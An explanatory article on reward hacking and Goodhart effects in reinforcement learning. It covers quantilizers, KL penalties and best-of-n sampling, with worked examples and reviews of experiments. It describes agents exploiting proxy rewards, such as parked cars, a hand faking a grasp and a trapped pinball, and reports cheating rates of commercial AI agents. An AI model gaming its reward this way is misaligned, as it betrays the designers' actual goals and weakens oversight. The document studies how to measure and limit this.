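# Satisficing, quantilizing and other limits on optimization in reinforcement learning: what the experiments show

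## What goes wrong when a proxy reward is optimized, and how is it measured?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Over many repetitions, training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward.

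Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they train the agent on a proxy reward, an imperfect score that is easier to compute, such as a speed reading, a suite of software tests or a model of people's preferences. The true reward is what the designers want, and the agent does not see it during training. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Goodharting is a fall in true reward while training raises the proxy reward. Researchers working on language models often call it overoptimization. It results from reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on the proxy by doing things that score badly on the true reward.

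AI agents now in commercial use differ widely in how often they do this. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. East Money's report on the results (2026) puts Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash last, at 62.8%.

### Fast traffic and long commutes

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated a highway that cars join from an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The agent drives the others. It observes the position and speed of each of its cars and that car's immediate neighbours, then sets the car's acceleration. The true reward goes up as commute time goes down. The proxy reward is the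 average speed of the cars, which seems a sensible measure for designers who want short commutes.

Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks learned to stop their cars on the on-ramp and never merge, which scores better on the proxy, average speed. For example, suppose twenty highway cars would have to slow from 30 to 28 metres per second to let one car in. If it merges, all 21 cars travel at 28. If it stays parked, twenty cars travel at 30 and one at zero, so the average is higher, at about 28.6, even though the passenger in the parked car never gets home.

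Average speed was a plausible proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when cars drive the way people do. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the same simulator and bases its definition of a proxy on a base policy, meaning the trusted or starting behaviour. In the simulator, the base policy imitates ordinary human driving. For language models, it is usually the model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is then defined as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them.

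That definition allows the two rewards to differ greatly in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so a record of human driving contains almost no cases in which speed is a poor guide to commute time. Optimizing the proxy leads the agent straight to those cases.

### Why true reward rises before it falls

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) sketch a typical pattern in which the proxy and true rewards rise together early in training, then the true reward peaks and falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. The amount of optimization can be measured by training time, the size of the agent's network or the distance from the base policy.

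Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found this rise and fall in language models. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the proxy is a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. Pan and colleagues found the same pattern over training time in the Atari game Riverraid, with a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement.

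Optimizing a proxy often lowers true reward, but not always. Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies across four simulated environments, and true reward dropped for five of them. In one of the other four cases, an agent flying a plane in Riverraid earned proxy reward for surviving long while shooting little, and the true reward was the game score. More capable agents shot less but survived much longer and passed more checkpoints, so they scored higher on both rewards. Four of the five harmful proxies produced what Pan and colleagues call a phase transition, in which the agent switches to a qualitatively different policy once the network passes a certain size, as when the cars stop merging. True reward could then drop abruptly, and extrapolating from smaller networks would have given little warning.

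Gao and colleagues separate two mechanisms that help explain the curve. One is noise. If the proxy reward equals the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed, then picking answers with a high proxy reward selects partly for quality and partly for errors that happen to raise the score, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, only half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. The proxy therefore overstates the improvement, but this noise alone cannot make the true reward fall, because the true reward still rises whenever the proxy reward does.

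Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to what they call extremal Goodhart, in which the policy moves into a region where the proxy's relation to the true reward no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model will keep giving high scores to longer answers, even past the length where padding stops helping. The parked cars are another example. A small error in the proxy matters little near the base policy, but it matters a great deal once training has pushed the policy toward the places where the error is largest.

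A better proxy would help, but a perfect one is hard to find. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is one point per clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot doesn't randomize which rooms it cleans. But Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including randomized ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so can't distinguish between policies. This is a strict, worst-case standard, and they leave open whether a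 hackable proxy might still be safe under limited optimization.

### Ways to limit the push

Several methods try to impose that limit. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the base policy's actions, ranked by proxy reward, instead of taking the best one. A satisficer aims for a reward that is good enough and gains nothing from more. A KL penalty reduces the reward in proportion to how far the policy has moved from the base policy. Early stopping ends training before the true reward falls far.

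KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy π and a base policy π₀ choosing among actions *a*, it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(*a*) ln(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)),

in units called nats, which go with the natural logarithm. Take a car on the on-ramp with two options, merging or stopping, and a base policy that stops it one time in a hundred. A new policy that stops it half the time has a divergence of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.61 nats. A policy that always stops it is at ln(1/0.01), about 4.61 nats. Had the base policy already stopped the car every other time, always stopping would come to only ln 2, about 0.69 nats. So the divergence depends on how unusual the new behaviour was to begin with, and it becomes infinite if the new policy does something that the base policy never does.

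The divergence does not depend on whether the unusual behaviour is good or bad. A brilliant manoeuvre that human drivers almost never try has the same divergence as an equally rare disastrous one. This is the basic reason to expect limits on divergence to rule out some good behaviour along with the bad.

### Two yardsticks, and the cost of caution

Experiments use two different yardsticks for the damage, and they can give opposite verdicts on the same run.

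The harm from optimizing a proxy reward can be measured in two ways. The first is the drop from the peak, which is the best true reward the policy reached during optimization minus its true reward at the end. The second compares the final true reward with that of the base policy, where optimization started. Laidlaw and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" only when the optimized policy has the lower true reward. They reason that a merely mediocre optimized policy need not count as hacked, but a designer whose policy ends up worse than the base policy might as well have kept the base policy.

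Suppose a base policy has a true reward of 50. Run A climbs to 80 and falls back to 60, while run B reaches 52 and ends at 45. Measured by the drop from the peak, A is much worse, because it lost 20 points and B lost 7. Measured against the base policy, only B failed. The comparison with the base policy is useful for judging whether training was worth doing, and the drop from the peak for judging whether it went on too long, since that drop is the reward a perfectly timed stop would have saved.

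Real stopping rules are not perfectly timed, and their benefit is less closely tied to the amount of Goodharting. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that runs with more Goodharting tended to have more to gain from a cautious stopping rule, but a linear fit on the amount of Goodharting explained only 23% of the variation in that gain.

Each measure also has a practical weakness. Finding the peak requires measuring the true reward throughout the run, and if those measurements are noisy, the highest will tend to be too high, which exaggerates the drop. Comparing against the base policy requires only two measurements, but the result depends on which base policy is chosen, because a weak one is easy to beat.

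There is also a cheap way to pass both tests, which is to do nothing. A policy that never leaves the base policy has no peak to fall from and cannot end up below its starting point. Any verdict on these methods therefore needs a measure of what they give up. Recovered gain serves that purpose here. It is the improvement in true reward over the base policy, as a share of the improvement from training on the true reward itself:

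recovered gain = (final − base) / (trained on true reward − base).

If training directly on the true reward would have reached 90 in the example above, run A recovered 10 of a possible 40 points, or 25%. It would have recovered 75% if stopped at its peak. Run B's recovered gain is negative because it finished below the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues do not use the term, but they publish the numbers it requires. In their traffic simulator, for instance, an ordinary KL penalty recovered about 70% of the possible gain at the best of several penalty strengths. A designer who cannot see the true reward could not have chosen the strength by comparing results in this way.

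The percentage recovered can also exceed 100%. One of their methods recovered about 124% in a small gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes and the proxy gives extra reward for standing in a sprinkler from which every plant looks watered. Training on the true reward had evidently not found the best policy available, so the denominator was too small.

### Who supplies the true reward?

All of these measurements assume that somebody can look up the true reward. This is easy in a simulator, because the researchers write both reward functions and keep one of them from the agent. They also choose which one to call "true", and two studies that used the same kind of simulator of blood glucose in diabetic patients chose differently. Pan and colleagues used a measure of health risk as the proxy and counted the economic cost of treatment in the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues roughly reversed this,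 with patient health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritized the cost of insulin. Both are legitimate experiments on what happens when two objectives diverge, but they don't establish what a diabetic patient should want.

Measuring true quality is harder for language models, because no formula gives the quality of an answer. People can judge it, but their judgements are expensive, and tracing a curve takes a great many of them, especially when the differences between nearby points are small. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model, a large model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that stood in for human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers used these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized language models against the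 proxies. They could score the policy with the gold model at every stage of optimization without collecting human judgements. They also shifted the scale so that the base policy's average score was zero, which makes both yardsticks easy to read. The drop is the distance below the peak, and a negative score means the policy has become worse than the base policy.

A gold reward model is still a model, with errors that a policy can exploit. Laidlaw and colleagues also used a large reward model as the true reward in their language-model experiment, but they did not train a policy on it because they found that, with enough optimization, the policy could hack the gold model as well. Their language-model results therefore have no upper reference point, so nobody can compute a recovered gain from them.

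Gao and colleagues name two further problems with their setup. First, it measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model's labels and what people want. Human judges can also be fooled. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. Second, reward models resemble one another. If the proxy and the gold model have the same flaw, a policy that exploits it will score well on both, and the experiment will record an improvement. For this reason, gold-model experiments probably understate Goodharting, though it is hard to say by how much.

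For agents that write code or operate a computer, there is often no gold score, so researchers have to detect cheating directly. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspection and language-model judges can both be unreliable. It instead plants exploits in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count of how often agents use the planted exploits, but it does not show how far true reward falls from its peak or how it compares with the base policy's.

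## How does each method limit optimization, and what does it guarantee?

Quantilizers, KL penalties and best-of-*n* sampling (drawing *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward) all start from the base policy and make high-scoring actions more likely. They differ in how much they can raise the probability of a rare action, which matters because the worst exploits are often actions the base policy almost never takes.

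In an invented example, an agent chooses one action from a large set. Under the base policy, 99.9% of choices are ordinary actions, whose true reward equals their proxy reward, and these rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The other 0.1% are exploits, with a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −10. The base policy's average true reward is 0.999 × 0.5 − 0.001 × 10, or about 0.49. An agent that maximizes the proxy always picks an exploit and gets −10. An agent trained on the true reward would get 1.

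### Quantilizers cap every probability

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. A *q*-quantilizer picks among the top fraction *q* of actions in the same proportions as the base policy would. Each action it keeps becomes 1/*q* times as likely as under the base policy, and every other action gets probability zero. If the cut-off lands partway through an action, that action gets the remaining probability. When *q* = 1, the quantilizer is the same as the base policy. As *q* approaches zero, it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions the base policy sometimes takes.

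When the cut-off falls between two actions, the ratio π(*a*)/π₀(*a*) is 1/*q* for every action the quantilizer keeps, so the KL divergence is ln(1/*q*), or about 2.30 nats for *q* = 0.1. Otherwise the divergence is a little less.

In the example, the exploits have the highest proxy reward, so a 0.1-quantilizer keeps all of them, and their share of choices rises from 0.1% under the base policy to 1%. The other 99% are ordinary actions with rewards from about 0.90 to 1, averaging about 0.95. The average true reward is therefore 0.99 × 0.95 − 0.01 × 10, or about 0.84. The recovered gain is about 69%, despite the tenfold increase in exploits.

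Taylor's guarantee generalizes this calculation. The hidden reward is the true reward minus the proxy reward, and it is called a hidden cost when it is negative. An exploit in the example has a hidden cost of 12. If the hidden reward is never positive, a *q*-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/*q* times the base policy's. This holds because expected hidden cost is a sum of probabilities times costs, the quantilizer raises no probability by more than a factor of 1/*q*, and no cost is negative. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the upper bound as 10 times the base policy's cost for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

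Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the result as a floor under the true reward. If the base policy's expected hidden cost is at most *k*, then

expected true reward ≥ expected proxy reward − *k*/*q*.

The base policy in the example has an expected hidden cost of 0.001 × 12 = 0.012. The 0.1-quantilizer's expected proxy reward is about 0.96, so the floor is 0.96 − 0.012/0.1 = 0.84, which is exactly what it achieves. The example is a worst case for quantilizers because all the hidden cost is at the very top of the proxy ranking.

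The designer can't see the hidden reward, so has to assume a value for *k*. Carey justifies this by analogy with teaching: a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions has to get it right in the demonstrations. For example, a designer might leave "don't break the furniture" out of a cleaning robot's reward, but people cleaning a house rarely break the furniture, so a robot that imitates them should lose little hidden reward.

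### Why quantilizers are optimal, and when they aren't

Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee of this kind. Suppose an adversary chooses the hidden reward after seeing the agent's policy, subject only to the limit *k* on the base policy's expected hidden cost. The adversary does the most damage by putting the entire cost on the action whose probability the agent has multiplied the most. If that multiplier is 10, the agent's expected hidden cost is 10*k*, regardless of how it treats the other actions. So the agent may as well use the full multiplier on every high-scoring action, since this raises the expected proxy reward without making the worst case worse. A 0.1-quantilizer does this by multiplying the probabilities of the top tenth of actions by 10 and dropping the rest.

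An agent that gives any probability to an action the base policy never takes has no guarantee, because the adversary can make that action arbitrarily bad without changing the base policy's expected cost.

The theorem doesn't determine which *q* to use. A smaller *q* raises the proxy reward but multiplies the possible hidden cost, and the best compromise depends on *k*. If the proxy reward barely varies among the base policy's actions, selecting among them gains little, and plain imitation may have the best worst-case guarantee.

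A more serious limitation is that the guarantee requires an upper limit on the hidden reward. Suppose half of the base policy's actions have a hidden reward of +1,000 and the other half −1,000. The average is zero, so the base policy looks safe. But if the bad half scores slightly higher on the proxy, a 0.5-quantilizer will choose only bad actions, and its expected hidden cost will be 1,000 because the good actions no longer offset the bad ones. Taylor recognized this problem, and MIRI lists it as a known weakness of quantilizers, which behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

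If the hidden reward has a known upper limit *c*, the guarantee still holds but is weaker. Carey shows that the guaranteed minimum true reward falls by a further *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*. For a 0.1-quantilizer, that is nine points for each point of *c*.

Carey then extends the analysis to two other cases. If hidden costs have a limit *c* but hidden benefits don't, quantilizing is no longer the best choice. Maximizing the proxy guarantees the highest available proxy reward minus *c*, because *c* is the most that can go wrong. Imitating the base policy guarantees its expected proxy reward minus *k*. One of these two always has the best guarantee, and which one depends on the numbers. (The theorem as printed puts the ceiling for every strategy at the lower of the two guarantees. That can't be right, since imitation and maximization each achieve their own, but the proof does support a ceiling at the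 higher one.)

If the hidden reward is unbounded in both directions, only imitating the base policy has a guarantee. Any other policy takes some action more often than the base policy does, and another less often. An adversary can lower the hidden reward for the first action and raise it for the second by enough to keep the base policy's average unchanged. Large enough changes make the other policy's average arbitrarily low.

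An upper limit is plausible for a narrow job where most of the effects the designer forgot to include in the reward are harmful. It is much less plausible for an agent with open-ended effects on the world, where ordinary human actions can also have large benefits that the reward leaves out.

Quantilizing each decision separately weakens the guarantee over a sequence of decisions. An agent that quantilizes ten successive choices at *q* = 0.5 makes each of them at most twice as likely as the base policy would, but it can make a particular sequence of ten up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. The larger factor doesn't matter if the hidden harm is a sum of small harms from unrelated steps, because the factor of 2 then applies to each step, but it can be very dangerous if the damage requires a specific combination of individually innocuous steps. Ranking whole sequences and quantilizing once restores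 the original guarantee, but the agent then has to evaluate complete plans in advance.

Satisficing is closely related to quantilizing. If a satisficer picks at random, in the base policy's proportions, among all actions whose proxy reward clears a threshold, it is a quantilizer whose *q* is the share of base-policy actions that clear the threshold. But the designer sets the threshold and may not know what *q* it implies. In the example, a threshold of 0.9 gives a *q* of about 0.1, and a threshold of 1.5 leaves only exploits.

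### Best-of-*n* sampling

Best-of-*n* is popular for language models because it needs no further training of the base policy. It can choose an answer only if that answer is among the *n* draws, so the chance of choosing it is at most *n* times its probability on a single draw. Taylor's argument therefore also applies: if the hidden reward is never positive, the expected hidden loss is at most *n* times the base policy's.

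Best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer both make an answer at most 10 times as likely as it is under the base policy, but best-of-10 approaches that cap gradually. Ignoring ties, best-of-*n* makes an answer that beats a fraction *F* of the base policy's answers *n* × *F*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. For *n* = 10, this multiplier is 10 at the very top, about 3.9 at the 90th percentile and about 0.02 at the median. The 0.1-quantilizer applies the full factor of 10 to every answer in the top tenth, so it gets more proxy reward under the same cap.

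The smoother shape gives best-of-*n* a lower KL divergence than the quantilizer. The standard formula is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.40 nats for *n* = 10, compared with 2.30 for the quantilizer. Researchers generally treated this formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two possible answers, each with probability one half. More draws make the better answer nearly certain, but the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice in *n* draws, which is a reasonable assumption for long texts but a poor one for multiple-choice questions.

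In the running example, best-of-10 returns an exploit whenever any of its ten draws is one, which happens about 1% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰). Otherwise it returns the best of ten ordinary actions, whose true reward averages 10/11. Overall, its true reward averages about 0.80. Best-of-100 returns an exploit 9.5% of the time, and its true reward averages about −0.06, which is worse than the base policy's.

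### KL penalties charge for the average, not the extreme

A KL penalty works differently. The designer chooses a coefficient β, and training maximizes

Σ π(*a*) *r*(*a*) − β KL(π‖π₀),

where *r*(*a*) is the proxy reward. The policy that does this best has a simple form:

π\*(*a*) = π₀(*a*) exp(*r*(*a*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives *r*(*a*) = β ln(π\*(*a*)/π₀(*a*)) + β ln *Z*. Putting this into the objective makes the base policy cancel out, and what remains is

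β ln *Z* − β KL(π‖π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is a negative divergence, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*.

Under this formula, two answers with the same reward keep the relative probability they had under the base policy, as Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. If one correct solution was three times as common as another, equally rewarded one, it stays three times as common.

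A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the proxy rewards. The KL-penalized policy also responds to their size, because it weights each action's base probability by the exponential of its proxy reward divided by β. It therefore has no fixed cap, independent of the rewards, on how much likelier an action can become. With β = 0.3 in the example, exploits get a weight of exp(2/0.3), about 786, while the best ordinary action gets exp(1/0.3), about 28. After dividing by *Z*, which is about 8.89, exploits are about 88 times likelier than under the base policy and make up 8.8% of choices. The ordinary actions have an average true reward of about 0.74, so the policy's average true reward is 0.912 × 0.737 − 0.088 × 10, or about −0.21.

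The penalized policy does far worse than the 0.1-quantilizer, even though its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.64 nats, roughly a quarter of the quantilizer's 2.30. The quantilizer's divergence comes mostly from discarding 90% of the base policy's behaviour, nearly all of it mediocre and harmless. The penalized policy keeps most of that behaviour, but part of its smaller divergence comes from making exploits more likely.

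*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same effect for two groups of answers. Answers in one group always earn a reward of 1, while answers in the other usually earn 0 and occasionally earn a large reward *R*. Suppose *R* is 5 and occurs once in a hundred times. The steady group has a much higher average reward, 1 against 0.05, and training with β = 1 still favours it. With β = 0.5, the rare large rewards dominate the exponential average, and training favours the other group by a factor of about 30. A trend that holds under light optimization can therefore reverse when the penalty is relaxed.

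### What a KL budget allows

A designer can also fix a KL budget *K* and let training optimize freely within it. The best policy under a budget has the same exponential form as under a KL penalty, with β set so that the policy uses up the budget. In practice, developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target.

A budget does limit how common a rare event can become. Suppose the event has probability *p* under the base policy and *x* under the new one. Lumping all actions into "event" and "no event" can only reduce the divergence, so *K* must be at least

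*x* ln(*x*/*p*) + (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − *p*)).

This in turn is at least *x* ln(1/*p*) − ln 2, because the uncertainty in a yes-or-no event is never more than ln 2. Rearranging gives

*x* ≤ (*K* + ln 2) / ln(1/*p*).

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, prove a more general version for averages over many events. Making an exploit a thousand times rarer under the base policy lowers a quantilizer's ceiling on its probability by a factor of a thousand, but lowers a KL budget's ceiling much less, because the KL bound has a logarithm in its denominator.

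If a policy's KL divergence from the base policy is limited to 2.30 nats, the same as the 0.1-quantilizer's, it can still perform an exploit with base probability *p* = 0.001 up to about 43% of the time. For an exploit that the base policy performs once in a million times, the limit is about 22%. A 0.1-quantilizer would perform these exploits at most 1% and 0.001% of the time, respectively. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an approximation for the divergence required: raising a very rare output to a small share α of all outputs takes about α ln(α/*p*) nats. Raising an output from 0.1% to 10% therefore takes less than half a nat.

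A KL budget therefore gives no guarantee like Taylor's. Suppose the one-in-a-million exploit has a hidden cost of 12,000, so the base policy's expected hidden cost is still 0.012 and the 0.1-quantilizer's is still at most 0.12. A policy with a KL budget of 2.30 nats could perform the exploit about 20% of the time, for an expected hidden cost of about 2,400. Whether training finds such a policy depends on how highly the proxy scores the exploit. Kwa and colleagues study the extreme case, in which the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.

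A guarantee is possible if the proxy's errors have a known range. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows that if the error varies by at most *M*, moving a distance KL from the base policy can change the expected error by at most *M* × √(KL/2). In the example *M* is 12, and the bound for the β = 0.3 policy is about 6.8, while the actual change is about 1.05. At 2.30 nats the bound is about 12.9, which exceeds the largest possible error and so rules out nothing. Wahi also warns against ranking methods by distance alone, because the effect on error depends on whether a method moves probability toward the places where the proxy is wrong.

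### The same example under different settings

Every method in the example can do well or badly depending on its setting. The table gives the exact results, rounded.

| Policy | Share of exploits | Average true reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.1% | 0.49 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 1% | 0.84 | 2.30 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 10% | −0.10 | 4.61 |
| Best-of-10 | 1% | 0.80 | 1.40 |
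| Best-of-100 | 9.5% | −0.06 | 3.62 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.4% | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 8.8% | −0.21 | 0.64 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.208 | 37% | −3.2 | 2.30 |

A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks exploits 10% of the time and does worse than the base policy. At *q* = 0.001 it would pick only exploits. The guarantee holds in both cases, but limiting hidden cost to 100 or 1,000 times the base policy's gives little protection when one in a thousand of the base policy's choices is already a disaster. The safe range for *q* depends on how common exploits are under the base policy. If they made up 1% of its choices instead of 0.1%, even the 0.1-quantilizer would average about −0.14.

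The KL-penalized policy does better with a larger β. At β = 1, exploits are only about four times as likely as under the base policy, and the average true reward is 0.54, slightly above the base policy's. But the gain is only about 9%, and no other value of β does noticeably better. A penalty strong enough to suppress exploits also removes most of the preference for good ordinary actions over mediocre ones.

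That comparison depends heavily on the exploits' proxy reward of 2, which is twice that of the best ordinary action. If it were 1, a KL penalty with β = 0.1 would average about 0.79 at a divergence of 1.30 nats, almost the same as best-of-10. If it were 3, the β = 0.3 policy would pick exploits 73% of the time and average about −7.1. The 0.1-quantilizer gets 0.84 in all three cases because the exploits are always at the top of the ranking. Choosing *q* well requires some idea of how often the base policy picks exploits, and choosing β well also requires knowing how far the proxy overrates them.

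## Have quantilizers worked when they were built?

Direct tests of quantilizers are few and small. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, built one for a gridworld, and Carey built quantilizers for three simple games from recordings of people playing them. In both cases the quantilizers averaged more true reward than agents that maximized the proxy reward. Carey's quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in only one of the three games.

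### A gridworld with one corrupt tile

The gridworld has 25 tiles, and the agent can step in four directions or stay put. One tile is corrupt, with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. There are also one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9 on both measures, and empty tiles are worth 0.1. An agent that maximizes the proxy will therefore go to the corrupt tile and stay there.

The quantilizer chooses among tiles, not moves. It moves at random until it has visited every tile, lists those with a proxy reward of at least δ, picks one of them at random, goes there and stays. δ is therefore a reward threshold, not the fraction *q*. With two goal tiles, any δ between 0.1 and 0.9 leaves the same three tiles on the list, so *q* is 3/25, or 12%. The quantilizer should pick the corrupt tile a third of the time, compared with 4% for a base policy that picks any tile at random.

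Everitt and colleagues ran each agent 100 times, for a million steps each time. They compared the quantilizer with Q-learning, a standard method, and with a softmax version of it. Q-learning estimates the future reward from each move and usually takes the move with the highest estimate. The softmax version picks moves at random but favours those with higher estimates. The table gives the average true reward per step and the standard deviation between runs. The last row is a calculation from the quantilizer's definition.

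| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 ± 0.00004 | 0.031 ± 0.005 | 0.009 ± 0.0001 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 ± 0.00006 | 0.074 ± 0.0005 | 0.111 ± 0.0006 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 ± 0.35 | 0.594 ± 0.43 | 0.738 ± 0.35 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 ± 0.27 | 0.621 ± 0.42 | 0.666 ± 0.39 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 ± 0.18 | 0.504 ± 0.45 | 0.765 ± 0.32 |
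| Expected from the definition | 0.45 ± 0.45 | 0.60 ± 0.42 | 0.72 ± 0.36 |

Q-learning spent about 90% of its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizers earned roughly as much proxy reward as Q-learning, and far more true reward when there were two or four goal tiles.

Their large standard deviations arise because each run makes a single all-or-nothing choice. A run earns 0.9 per step from then on if it picks a goal tile and nothing if it picks the corrupt tile. With two goal tiles, about a third of runs should fail completely. A designer who runs many agents may find that acceptable, but it is much less attractive to one who runs a single agent.

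For two and four goal tiles, the results are close to what the definition implies, and the differences between thresholds are about what chance would produce. With one goal tile, all three thresholds leave the same two tiles, so each should average a true reward of about 0.45, but δ = 0.8 averaged only 0.049. Proxy and true reward differ only on the corrupt tile, and by exactly 1, so the gap between their averages is the share of time spent there. At δ = 0.8 that share was 93%, far too high to be chance over 100 runs, so the program probably departed from the simple definition. Everitt and colleagues note that the best δ varied with the number of goal tiles, but they don't explain why.

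The poor result is awkward because, when one tile in 25 is corrupt, δ = 0.8 has the best guarantee in the paper's theorem, an average true reward of at least 0.64. However, the guarantee assumes that high rewards are common. For example, at least half the tiles must be worth 0.5 or more, but most tiles in this gridworld are worth 0.1.

The share of the possible gain that the quantilizer recovers varies just as widely. Suppose the base policy picks a tile at random and stays there, and the best possible policy stays on a goal tile. The quantilizer with δ = 0.8 then recovered about 80% of the possible gain when there were four goal tiles, but did slightly worse than the base policy when there was only one.

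### Why it matters what the agent randomizes over

Softmax also chooses at random, but it did little better than Q-learning. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt state that looks slightly better. With 100 actions, a softmax agent ends up in the corrupt state at least 99% of the time, while a quantilizer that picks between the two states ends up there half the time.

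Picking at random among high-scoring policies has the same flaw, because many policies may collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a more general quantilizer for environments where an agent can't stay in one place. It finds policies that earn their proxy reward in separate sets of states, and it is more likely to pick a policy that earns reward in many states. But it has to evaluate every policy first, and a grid of 25 tiles with five moves per tile has about 3 × 10¹⁷ deterministic policies. Everitt and colleagues describe the general agent as unsuitable for practical use.

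### Learning from human players

Carey avoided this search by using human play as the base policy. The method ranks recorded episodes by their total proxy reward, keeps the top fraction *q* and trains a neural network to predict what the player did in each situation (behavioural cloning). Cloning every episode (*q* = 1) gives plain imitation. Carey also trained a reinforcement learning agent to maximize the proxy in each game.

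| Game | Human episodes | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | −1 per step until the car reaches the flag | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Length of the episode plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for time the ball spends trapped between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there |

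Carey recorded the Mountain Car episodes by hand and shared the work on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a student volunteer. (The counts for the two Hopper players add up to 3,735, not 3,835.) The pinball episodes came from an existing collection of human Atari games.

In all three games, the maximizer earned a high proxy reward and a low true reward, and the quantilizers earned more true reward. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also beat imitation substantially, but quantilizers with larger *q* did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong.

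The paper is also inconsistent about which quantilizers Carey tested. The methods section gives a range of *q* from 0.125 to 0.5, but the caption of the results chart lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The one clear success, at *q* = 0.01, is outside the range in the methods section. Each result comes from five training runs. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained on the true reward, so the recovered gain can't be calculated.

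### Why theory favoured the wrong game

Video Pinball is the only one of the three games where Taylor's guarantee applies, because its hidden reward is a penalty and so is never positive. It should have been the best case for quantilizers, but the guarantee only sets a minimum, and even a perfect quantilizer can meet it while doing worse than imitation.

Carey's pinball agents probably weren't close to perfect quantilizers. Proxy reward rose as *q* fell in the other two games, as it should when the network learns from higher-scoring episodes, but it showed no clear trend in pinball. The networks apparently failed to reproduce what made the best episodes score well, so the pinball experiment is weak evidence of how a true quantilizer would perform.

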